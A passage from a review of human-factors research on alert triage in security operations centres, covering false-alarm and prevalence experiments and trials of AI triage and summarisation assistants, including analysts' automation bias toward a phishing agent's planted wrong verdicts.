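More automation was associated with better routine work but weaker situation awareness and poorer performance when people had to take over. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The workload results were less consistent than the average suggests, as workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

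The trade-off became much sharper when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The second figure can come from only a few experiments, because half of the 18 did not measure manual performance. Still, it is a reason to treat an AI tool that collects evidence differently from one that recommends a verdict.

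In these experiments, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. A SOC would face something similar if its triage agent went offline. An agent that keeps running but misclassifies an attack with high confidence is a different problem, because nobody knows they need to take over. The meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with questionnaire scores, so it gives no separate estimate of automation bias.

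*A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability* (Cooke, 2019) reviews experiments in which unreliable information damaged people's awareness more when a machine had already analysed it than when the machine had only collected it. Cooke then ran an experiment with 172 psychology students, who searched for intrusions with a simulated detector that was 60, 80 or 95 per cent reliable. Neither their accuracy nor their awareness differed between the conditions. This conflicts with the usual finding that people perform better with more reliable automation, but the students were new to the subject, and the result may reflect the task more than the detectors.

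Johnson (2025) still cites the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure as an established finding. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection of experiments reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace, where people and machines interact in ways that a simple task does not reproduce. All but four of the experiments used students, which is another reason for doubt. The meta-analysis supports a general expectation that AI in SOCs will involve this trade-off, but studies of security work have to measure its size.

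### When 50 or 86 per cent of alarms are false

Layman and Roden tested how false alarms affect the people who triage them. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, mainly from computing courses and mailing lists, and excluded one who had failed an attention check. Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate or dismiss 50 alarms. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86 per cent (43 of 50) were false for the other 26. Layman and Roden call this share the false alarm rate, which differs from the false-positive rate defined earlier.

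Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which the same account logs in from two distant cities in less time than the trip would take. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) describe building the alarms from real ones at the university. In one real threat, someone had logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 105 minutes, both times through an ordinary internet provider. In one false alarm, the logins came from Miami and London within 54 minutes, but the Miami login came through a mobile network. A phone abroad may connect through its home country, so its owner could have been in London for both logins. A written guide explained such patterns and listed typical travel times between the cities.

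Participants first practised on five alarms. They then worked at their own pace, without knowing how many alarms were false or learning whether their answers were right.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, median | 0.83 | 0.86 | No |
| Recall, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 | Tested by ranks, as above |
| Precision, median | 0.80 | 0.33 | Yes |
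| Time per alarm, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds | Yes |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes | Yes |
| Correct decisions, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 | No test reported |

The "47% lower" precision reported in the abstract is a fall of 47 percentage points, or 59 per cent in relative terms. The 40 per cent increase in time is relative.

Participants were, if anything, slightly less likely to escalate a given harmless alarm when false alarms were more common. The average recall and the average share of correct decisions imply that they escalated about 28 per cent of harmless alarms when half of all alarms were false, and about 23 per cent when 86 per cent were false. These figures do not support the conclusion, which the precision result might suggest, that false alarms made people worse at telling threats from harmless events.

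Precision fell because there were more harmless alarms and fewer threats to escalate. Suppose people who saw mostly false alarms had escalated at the same rates as those who saw half false alarms (78 per cent of threats and 28 per cent of harmless alarms). They would have escalated 5.5 of the 7 threats and 12 of the 43 harmless alarms, for a precision of 31 per cent, close to the median of 33 per cent that Layman and Roden observed. The base rate can therefore explain nearly all of the difference without any decline in judgment. In a SOC, a tier 2 analyst would still find that two out of three escalated alarms were harmless.

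The extra time is harder to interpret. Layman and Roden suggest that people spend more effort checking an unreliable system, or that those who saw only seven threats never formed a clear idea of what a threat looked like. Alternatively, false alarms may take longer to judge than real ones, so a queue with more of them would take longer even if nobody's behaviour changed. If this were the whole explanation, a false alarm would have to take about 24 seconds and a real one about 8. Layman and Roden did not compare times for the two kinds of alarm, but they recommend doing so.

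The similar recall is encouraging but far from conclusive. Each participant in the 86 per cent group saw only seven threats, so missing one lowered their recall by 14 percentage points. The group's median recall was slightly higher than the 50 per cent group's, but its average was 9 points lower because some participants did very badly. The weakest escalated two of the seven threats. An experiment with 51 participants could easily fail to detect a loss of recall that would worry a SOC manager.

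NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly on any of the six items. Participants also reported the same average confidence in their decisions. Yet they took 40 per cent longer to work through a queue of mostly false alarms, so a SOC that relied only on self-ratings could overlook the extra work.

### Rare attacks and long watches

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks (3, 15 or 60 per person). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, dropping more steeply as the share of attacks approached zero.

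When software blocks most attacks before anyone sees them, people encounter attacks less often and become more likely to miss the ones that get through. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". An attacker could exploit it by keeping attacks rare.

An AI filter for alerts can have the opposite effect. If it mainly removes false alerts, the share of real threats in the queue rises. The filter in the earlier worked example raised that share from 1 per cent to almost 9 per cent. If the prevalence effect applies to alerts as it does to emails, analysts should recognise a larger share of the threats that remain. The effect depends on whether the software removes more attacks or more harmless material from what people see.

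The rarity of threats can also affect what people learn. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, gave 38 people ten practice rounds of 25 network events, with a new event appearing every four seconds. Threats made up 12 per cent of the practice events for 20 participants and 52 per cent for the other 18. A threat was any event that came from a user outside the company and had set off an alert, but participants had to work out this rule for themselves. After each round, they learned how many of their answers were right, but not which ones.

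Everyone then took the same test, in which 32 per cent of events were threats. People who had practised with many threats caught 81 per cent of them, and people who had practised with few caught 37 per cent. False alarms did not differ significantly between the groups. The participants' written explanations suggest that the second group missed more threats because they had not learned to recognise a threat, rather than because of fatigue. They often looked for the word "malicious", which was an unreliable sign, and neglected the alerts, whereas the first group paid attention to where the user was and whether there was an alert.

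A SOC can apply this by adding extra attacks to training without changing its live queue. Dutt and colleagues also used a model of their participants to predict results on a test in which only 4 per cent of events were threats. People trained on many threats were predicted to catch 76 per cent of them, against 46 per cent for people trained on fewer, but to wrongly flag 16 per cent of harmless events, against 4 per cent. Nobody took that test, so these figures are only predictions. In a real queue, where nearly all events are harmless, the extra false positives could outweigh the benefit.

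In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) examined the rarity of targets together with pace and time on watch. Twenty-four volunteers spent 40 minutes watching a scrolling list of internet addresses and port numbers, the numbers that identify a service on a computer. They had to press a key within three seconds whenever the newest entry matched one still on the screen. Matches appeared in either 5 or 20 per cent of updates, and the list updated either 8 or 16 times a minute. Six people worked under each combination.

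| Updates per minute | Recall with 5% matches | Recall with 20% matches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 89% |
| 16 | 56% | 77% |

At the slower pace, the rarity of matches made no difference. At the faster pace it appeared to matter a lot, although the interaction between pace and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance. When matches were rare, people who worked fast saw twice as many as those who worked slowly, yet caught a much smaller share. A low number of attacks therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and people also need enough time to examine what surrounds the attacks.

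Average recall stayed near 80 per cent for half an hour, then fell to 69 per cent in the last ten minutes. Such percentages can rest on very few events. In the condition with slow updates and rare matches, each of the six participants saw only four matches in ten minutes, so the fall from 96 to 75 per cent came from five additional misses. Participants also reported high mental workload, even though the screen was mostly uneventful.

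Software could do this search for exact matches in a list perfectly. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people might have to look for a new attack pattern by eye until someone has programmed the detector to find it. The decline with time appears to affect professionals as well as novices. In an experiment by McIntire and others that Guidetti and colleagues review, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders memorised three suspicious combinations of address and port and watched for them while monitoring a graph of traffic. Their performance fell during 40-minute sessions as their blinking and pupil size changed.

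In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) used a simulated security console that spanned three monitors and required some security skills. Performance improved over time when they kept the task at its most difficult setting, and declined only when they raised the difficulty during the session. Difficulty increased along with time in that condition, so time alone may not explain the decline. Practice can evidently outweigh fatigue, at least for a while, so a SOC should not assume that every analyst gets worse after 20 minutes.

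Accuracy and workload can rise together. Sawyer (2015) ran experiments on driving, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions and found that more frequent targets raised both accuracy and NASA-TLX workload. People who find targets more often have more to respond to. An AI filter that reduces the number of alerts and raises the share that are real threats could therefore improve analysts' recall but make each alert more demanding.

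### Why the recall results differ

Layman and Roden found that recall did not fall significantly when there were more false alarms. The experiments on emails, training and vigilance, which were run under very different conditions, found that people caught fewer threats when threats were rare.

| Experiment | Share of real threats | Task | Recall or accuracy when threats were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
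| Layman and Roden | 50% or 14% of alarms | Judge every alarm at one's own pace, with a guide | No significant difference |
| Sawyer and Hancock | 20%, 5% or 1% of emails | Notice attacks during clerical work | Worst at 1% |
| Dutt and colleagues | 52% or 12% in training | Discover the rule; a new event every four seconds | 37% against 81% in a later test |
| Sawyer and colleagues | 20% or 5% of updates | Spot matches within three seconds | 72% against 83% |

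Layman and Roden explain their result by suggesting that recall may suffer only when threats are very rare. The lowest share of threats they tested was 14 per cent, and they read Sawyer and Hancock as having found the effect only at 1 per cent. If they are right, moderate numbers of false alarms would waste operators' time without making them miss attacks, and only an extremely noisy detector would do both. But rarity cannot explain everything, because Dutt and colleagues found a large difference with threats at 12 per cent.

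The amount of help people get probably matters as well. Layman and Roden gave participants a guide that described what a threat looked like, so they did not need to see many threats to learn the rule, whereas Dutt and colleagues' participants had to discover it themselves. Working SOCs can choose how much guidance to give their analysts. Kersten and colleagues' structured process, which raised junior analysts' recall, provided guidance for a wide range of alerts, while Layman and Roden's travel guide covered only one type.

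The experiments also differed in time pressure. Layman and Roden's participants could take as long as they liked, and those with more false alarms took longer, which may be how they kept up their recall. Sawyer and colleagues gave people three seconds, so anyone who needed more time missed the match. An analyst with an overfull queue works under time pressure somewhere between the two.

Finally, an alarm shows a person where to look and requires a decision. Layman and Roden's participants could misjudge an alarm but not overlook it. They also faced no penalty for escalating, and one whose alarms were 86 per cent false reported escalating doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Sawyer and Hancock's participants, by contrast, had to notice attacks while doing something else. A tool that presents every suspicious event to an analyst for a decision may therefore protect recall,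 provided the analyst has time to open every alert.

### The same attacks among fewer alerts

In practice, people often have to choose which alerts to investigate. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) tested this situation in *SAIBERSOC*. They inserted two attacks into recorded traffic from the network of Eindhoven University of Technology and replayed it on the equipment of a real SOC there. One attack imitated Mirai, malware that takes over devices by guessing passwords, and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in Exim, a mail server program, and set off one.

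Master's students worked in pairs as tier 1 analysts. For 32 pairs, the detection software used its default set of 19,731 rules. For another 31 pairs, the researchers switched off 2,753 (14 per cent) of these rules, mainly ones that flagged policy breaches such as using chat programs or Tor, a network that hides users' identities. The university permits such activity, so the alerts were benign triggers. Neither attack set off any of the disabled rules, so both groups could see the same evidence of the attacks, but the first group had more irrelevant alerts to look through.

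The pairs had 50 minutes to investigate and could then report up to five incidents. Rosso and colleagues counted an attack as found if the report gave the correct addresses of the attacker and the victim.

| | Default rules (32 pairs) | Fewer rules (31 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Found the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Found both | 1 | 7 |
| Reports of anything else | 54 | 60 |

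Removing the irrelevant rules made little difference to how many pairs found the conspicuous Mirai attack, but it nearly doubled the number that found the Exim attack, which produced a single alert. Recall for the two attacks together rose from 30 to 47 per cent. The differences for Exim and for finding both attacks were statistically significant.

Fewer irrelevant alerts did not help pairs understand an attack once they had found it. Of the pairs that found the Exim attack, eight of nine with the default rules identified how the attacker had got in, compared with 14 of 17 with fewer rules. The surplus alerts seem to have affected which events people examined, but to have had little effect on how well they examined them. Rosso and colleagues suggest that pairs with the default rules were overwhelmed, or spent so long on individual events that they never reached the second attack.

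This is the clearest experimental evidence here that benign triggers can cause missed attacks, and it fits Layman and Roden's result. People take longer over a queue full of false alarms when they can, and may keep their recall, but a session that ends after 50 minutes gives them no extra time. They are then most likely to miss the single alert that nothing else draws attention to. An AI filter that removed the same material should help in the same way, but Rosso and colleagues knew in advance that their change would not remove any alert from the attacks, which a real filter cannot guarantee.

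Pairs of students with fewer rules, and therefore fewer alerts, submitted slightly more reports of other events, perhaps because they had time to write them. The students also knew that there was at least one attack, received a bonus for finding one, and faced no penalty for a wrong report. In a working SOC, each wrong report would take up a more senior analyst's time.

### Students, short sessions and simulated alerts

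The main strength of these experiments is control. Researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so they could attribute differences in performance to the alerts, and they knew the correct answers, so they could count missed attacks. When a SOC installs a new filter, the filter's effect is harder to isolate because other things usually change at the same time.

Layman and Roden argue that their participants may not differ much from front-line analysts, since many SOCs assign triage to novices. This argument is fair for general skill, but it does not cover knowledge of a particular network, which an earlier experiment they cite found to matter more for accurate decisions than general expertise. A student in a laboratory would not have known what other students on that network usually do, and so could not have used that knowledge to settle the tunnel alert in the first section. How people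 handle alerts that depend on such knowledge remains open.

The alerts are also much simpler. Participants took 15 to 21 seconds over an impossible-travel alarm, while Kersten and colleagues estimate ten minutes for a real alert. They had six items of information on one page and did not need to search any logs. Some of their mistakes may have had little to do with false alarms. Roden and Layman found that several harmless alarms involving phones were especially hard for the 50 per cent group, and suspect that participants had missed or forgotten one line near the end of the guide.

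An hour-long experiment is too short to show the alert fatigue SOC staff would experience over weeks of night shifts. Layman and Roden's participants became faster over time, which could reflect practice or early fatigue. Participants also have little time in an hour to learn that a tool is nearly always right, so short experiments may underestimate automation bias. Researchers have since looked for this bias in professional security analysts.

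Realistic base rates are the hardest condition to reproduce. Layman and Roden would have needed 700 alarms to show each person seven threats at a base rate of 1 per cent, which would have taken more than four hours at the pace of their 86 per cent group. At 0.01 per cent, the share that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large centre, they would have needed 70,000 alarms and about 416 hours per participant. Rosso and colleagues designed their software partly to avoid this problem. A SOC can use it to insert known attacks into its live traffic, so that experienced analysts encounter them without warning, among real alerts, during ordinary shifts.

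## Trials of AI assistants with security analysts

In several recent trials, researchers gave security staff AI assistants, whereas people in the laboratory experiments above judged alerts without further help. Microsoft's trial is the most informative because it included deliberate mistakes in the AI's output.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and someone in the SOC must decide which are phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that gives each reported email a verdict and a short explanation. Bono works for Microsoft, and the product was not yet on general sale.

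The emails came from a random selection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 to be phishing and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors to see how analysts would respond. Bono gave ten phishing emails a false verdict of "not malicious", with an explanation adapted from a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one. Five harmless emails received a false verdict of "malicious".

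Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each a queue of 25 emails, 5 of them phishing. The agent's verdict was wrong on one phishing email and one harmless email in each queue. This gave it a recall and a precision of 80 per cent, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
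- The aware group (56 people) saw the five emails labelled malicious first, and could read the agent's verdict and explanation for every email. Bono told them that about 80 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts and without knowing that an AI had sorted them.

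For each email, participants opened a folder containing screenshots, the raw text and safe copies of any attachments. They earned between $35 and $85 for a serious attempt, depending on their speed and accuracy. Correctly identifying a phishing email counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

Every participant judged all 25 emails, although the real product automatically closes those it considers harmless. Bono estimated the effect of auto-closing afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on the five flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the other 20. The main results therefore describe a workflow that no participant used. They also depend on how common phishing is and how often the agent is right.

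| Share of emails that are phishing | Agent's precision and recall | Phishing emails found per minute, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times as many |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times as many |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times as many |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times as many |

The often-quoted figure of 6.5 and the reported 77 per cent improvement in accuracy are both based on the assumption that the agent never makes mistakes. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With auto-closing, analysts can wrongly flag a harmless email only if the agent has already flagged it, so if the agent makes no mistakes, the analysts' precision is bound to be perfect.

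About 83 per cent of the productivity gain came from auto-closing, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. Bono separated the two by also applying auto-closing to the blind group's answers. Much of the gain therefore came from leaving analysts fewer emails to read. If 12 per cent of emails are phishing, an analyst reads about eight emails for each phishing email without the agent, but only one with a perfect agent.

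The aware group took an average of 50 minutes to read all 25 emails, against 57 for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but 50 seconds is too short to read 25 emails.) The aware group did spend 53 per cent more time on each phishing email.

### When the agent was wrong

The planted errors show how the verdicts changed analysts' decisions. The table gives the share of analysts who called each kind of email malicious.

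| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group | Aware group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious | 82% | 88% | No |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% | No |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 35% | 14% | Yes |
| Phishing | Not malicious (wrong) | 83% | 54% | Yes |

The most worrying result is in the last row. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46 per cent of these attacks, while analysts without AI missed 17 per cent. Each person saw only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52.

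Bono concludes that analysts did not uncritically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the aware group was not significantly more likely to accept a wrong one. This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate tendency to follow the agent, because each analyst saw only one of these errors and nearly half of the control group flagged the same harmless emails without any prompting.

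The "not malicious" verdicts seem to have made analysts in the aware group require stronger evidence before calling an email malicious, with little effect on their ability to tell phishing from harmless email. Signal detection theory measures that ability with an index called *d*′, calculated as *z*(share of attacks flagged) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. From the last two rows of the table, *d*′ is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the aware group.

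Some of that caution was reasonable, since the analysts had heard that 95 per cent of these verdicts were correct, which was true. Relying on the verdicts spared them many false alarms, but it also meant that they missed the attacks the agent had mislabelled. In practice this is automation bias, even if each analyst was using the odds sensibly.

### The case for auto-closing

Bono argues that people should not review emails the agent classifies as harmless, because they will probably agree with the agent and the review takes a lot of time. Readers can use the paper's tables to calculate what such a review would achieve.

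With auto-closing, an agent with a recall of 80 per cent closes 20 per cent of the phishing emails. Analysts see the other 80 per cent and confirm 88 per cent of those, so total recall is 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70. If the aware analysts also reviewed the closed phishing emails, they would catch 54 per cent of them, adding 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.11 and raising recall to 0.81. The next table extends the calculation to one queue of 25 emails.

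| Arrangement | Recall | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 79–82% | 7 | 57 minutes |
| AI, with auto-closing | 70% | 0.5 | 13–17 minutes |
| AI, with review of every email | 81% | 3 | 50 minutes |

One of Bono's tables gives recall without AI as 79 per cent, but the figures in another work out at 82 per cent. The time under auto-closing is also approximate, because the average times for phishing and harmless emails imply 13 minutes, while the reported productivity gain implies about 17.

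Reviewing the closed emails is therefore worth more than Bono's argument suggests, since it recovers over half of the attacks that the agent missed. But the review is slow and produces false alarms. The analyst spends about 35 minutes on 20 emails and finds an average of 0.54 attacks, which is a little over an hour for each additional attack. The analyst also wrongly flags 14 per cent of the harmless emails among them, or about five false alarms per additional attack. At the 12 per cent phishing rate in Microsoft's own sample, each additional attack would take about two hours to find, with nine false alarms.

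Whether two hours is too much depends on the harm a missed email would do. At least one recipient was suspicious enough to report it, but others may have received the same message. Bono's own standard for safety was that recall should stay within about three percentage points of manual work. With an 80 per cent agent, auto-closing lowered recall by an estimated four points after adjusting for analysts' experience, and the unadjusted difference was nine points, so neither figure meets the standard. Bono concludes that the gains came without a loss of protection because the adjusted loss was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could not rule out a loss that matters.

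Hiding the verdicts might make the review more effective. If reviewers caught 83 per cent of the agent's misses, as the control group did, recall would rise to 0.87, but they would also flag 35 per cent of the harmless emails. Both percentages come from a queue that was one-fifth phishing, however. In a pile where only one email in 20 is an attack, the prevalence effect could lower the reviewers' recall.

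All these calculations assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to how hard an email is to classify. Bono planted errors on emails that the real agent had classified correctly, and most unaided analysts classified them correctly too. A real agent is more likely to fail on emails that also deceive people. Analysts would then catch fewer of its misses, which would strengthen the case for auto-closing and lower the recall of the whole system.

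### Longer investigations

Deciding whether a message is phishing takes a few minutes, but investigating an escalated alert can take an hour or more. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an AI agent from Dropzone AI on two escalated alerts. One concerned public access to a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud service, and the other concerned a series of failed logins to Entra, Microsoft's identity service.

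According to a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, the study randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate the alerts with or without the agent. The manual group used ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Researchers compared the answers with reference investigations written by experts, and counted a conclusion as accurate if it correctly stated whether the case needed further action.

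| | Manual | With the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage alert: accuracy | 68% | 97% |
| Storage alert: average time | 105 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Login alert: accuracy | 63% | 85% |
| Login alert: average time | 78 minutes | 30 minutes |

The accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and the times from Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. The advertised accuracy gains of "22–29%" are percentage points; the relative gains were 43 per cent on the storage alert and 35 per cent on the login alert. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts the manual group's accuracy much higher, at 86 and 81 per cent, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The lower figures are more likely to be right, since they match the alliance's headline claim and the sponsor's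 account.

The time savings are large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group contained better analysts. The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Each answer was scored on how many of seven expected steps it covered. From the first alert to the second, this score fell by 29 per cent in the manual group and 16 per cent in the AI group, and the alliance interprets the smaller drop as resistance to fatigue. But the two alerts posed different problems, and the second may have been harder to document fully. Analysts with the agent could also draw on its written findings, so a complete report does not necessarily mean they checked every step themselves.

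Both groups gave similar self-ratings, with difficulty between 2.4 and 2.6 and confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4, according to Virtualization Review. The agent shortened the work considerably without making it seem easier. The manual group was wrong far more often than the AI group but about as confident, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Virtualization Review takes the similar ratings as a sign that people did not rely too heavily on the AI, but an analyst who copied a correct verdict without checking it could have given the same ratings.

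The study could not test for automation bias because it did not plant any wrong verdicts. It also focused on alerts where an analyst must confirm a malicious finding. If both alerts required action, the accuracy figures measure only recall, and a tool that recommended action on every alert would have scored perfectly.

Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The alliance says the company is a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content, and that the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. The two statements are compatible. The study used only two alerts, so the result depends heavily on which ones the organisers chose, and independent analysis of the data cannot correct for that.

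An earlier Microsoft trial found smaller effects. Ndichu and colleagues report that 149 novices using the company's general security assistant worked 26 per cent faster and were 7 per cent more accurate. They describe the trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, without blinding or independent replication.

### Correcting an AI's draft

Analysts must also write up what they found, and colleagues, auditors and lawyers may later rely on the summary. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied this task with 18 Google analysts, two-thirds of whom had more than ten years' experience. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each of 50 closed incidents at Google, such as malware infections and exposed passwords, from the investigation notes.

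In the first part, 15 analysts compared the AI's summaries with those that colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human version in 61 per cent of 211 comparisons. In 42 per cent of comparisons they found factual errors in the AI's summary, and in 35 per cent they found important details missing. One AI summary wrongly stated that the team was working with a manufacturer, and another gave an incident's code name as the name of the malware. Analysts criticised the accuracy of the human summaries in only 4 per cent of comparisons.

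In the second part, analysts either edited an AI draft or wrote a summary from scratch. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both times include reading about the incident, which an analyst who had just investigated it would not need to do. A draft might therefore save a larger share of the writing time in practice, but the study could not measure that separately.

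Analysts found 48 per cent of the 75 drafts easier to edit than to write from scratch, and 17 per cent harder. They corrected at least one factual error in 59 per cent of the drafts. Of the 13 analysts who completed a final survey, seven said that writing from scratch was more mentally demanding and four said that editing was. One analyst said that drafts with invented details took more time than they saved, because every statement then needed checking. Another valued writing summaries as a chance to step back and check that the investigation had covered every question.

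Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77 per cent of 150 comparisons and the originals in 11 per cent. This suggests that an AI draft corrected by a person can be better than either one's work alone, but the conditions favoured the edited drafts, because the original writers were doing real work, possibly in a hurry, while the editors were taking part in an experiment. Kramer and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison with the summaries that participants wrote from scratch under the same conditions as the editors. The judges stated a preference and did not count errors, so the study does not establish how many of the AI's mistakes the editors missed.

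The effort needed to check an assistant's findings depends partly on how it presents its evidence. The first version of the university SOC's Companion reported its lookup results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the pages used in the lookups. Because the model could produce only text, not images, analysts could trust a screenshot without repeating the lookup. They used the Companion on 105 more tickets over the next two months and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90 per cent of their reports. Screenshots make facts easier to confirm, but the analyst still has to judge whether those facts amount to an attack.

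### Who follows wrong advice

People with less expertise may find it harder to recognise a bad suggestion. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two groups of non-experts. In one task, 34 people from various fields each classified six emails, half of them phishing. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background, none of them professional analysts, each classified four samples of network traffic, half of them intrusions. Everyone worked on half of the items alone and discussed the other half with a language model (Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic).

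| Task | Measure | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 91% | 100% | 94% |
| Intrusions | Precision | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Intrusions | Recall | 59% | 50% | 75% |

On the intrusion task, people working with the model caught a larger share of attacks than people or the model did alone. Designers hope for this result because it means people used some of the model's help without adopting all its mistakes. Practice may explain part of the gain, since everyone did the task alone first. Tariq and colleagues varied the order in the phishing task, where the improvement was smaller.

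The conversation records show that participants corrected a wrong answer after the model gave the right one in 14 phishing cases and 14 intrusion cases. They abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one in 3 phishing cases and 5 intrusion cases. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 8 phishing cases and 6 intrusion cases, so ignoring good advice was more common than switching to a wrong answer in both tasks.

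These totals understate the danger of a wrong answer, because the model rarely gave one. In the intrusion task, 13 per cent of its responses were wrong, which would be about six across the 48 sessions that Tariq and colleagues analysed. If so, participants who had started with the right answer followed most of the model's mistakes.

About half of the model's answers on phishing were definite, such as "This is a phishing email", and the rest were hedged. The odds that people would follow an answer were nearly five times as high when it was definite, though definite wording did not guarantee that the answer was right. One participant worried that the AI "convinced me to change my mind (easily)". Some people also disregarded correct answers that sounded unsure.

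Experienced analysts at the university SOC behaved differently, at least when the Companion suspected an attack. Banstola and colleagues compared its draft verdicts with the final reports on 108 tickets. In all seven direct contradictions, the Companion had written "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Analysts also deleted the recommended action from about a third of the drafts but usually kept the evidence. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts did not trust the tool blindly.

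The counts in the paper also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most tickets are harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated them to check for missed threats. This fits the pattern in Microsoft's trial, in which analysts scrutinised warnings but were much readier to accept that an alert was harmless. That tendency is more dangerous than the reverse because a wrongly closed alert seldom gets a second look.

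### What the trials measured

The studies differ so much in design that their percentages cannot be averaged.

| Study | Who was behind it | Speed | Accuracy | Workload | Response to AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Microsoft, which makes the agent | Measured | Known answers | Not measured | Planted errors |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Industry association; commissioned by Dropzone AI, which makes the agent | Measured | Two alerts with model answers | Difficulty ratings | Not tested |
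| Kramer and colleagues | Mostly Google staff, testing a Google model | Measured | Experts' preferences | Ratings of effort and mental demand | Errors counted before editing only |
| Tariq and colleagues | CSIRO, Australia's national science agency | Not measured | Known answers | Not measured | Natural errors, counted |
| Banstola and colleagues | University team with US government and Navy funding | Measured, but with no measured manual times | No known answers | Comments only | Natural errors, if analysts noticed them |

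Companies with a product to promote were behind the two studies that report the largest gains. That alone does not discredit them, and Microsoft published the figures that let readers question its conclusion. The table also shows that evidence on workload is limited. Google's analysts leaned towards finding AI drafts less demanding, Dropzone's users found their investigations no easier, and Microsoft did not ask about workload.

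Llama 2, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are far behind the models of late 2026, which probably make fewer of the mistakes seen in these studies. It is much less certain that analysts have become better at catching the mistakes that remain.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. The experiment measured accuracy, time, trust and NASA-TLX workload, and none of the studies in the table measured all four. Every participant received some form of explanation, so the experiment can compare explanations but cannot show whether people work better with the AI than without it. Explanations do not always help. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites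 an earlier field deployment in which analysts made little use of a tool that explained its output, and their accuracy did not improve.

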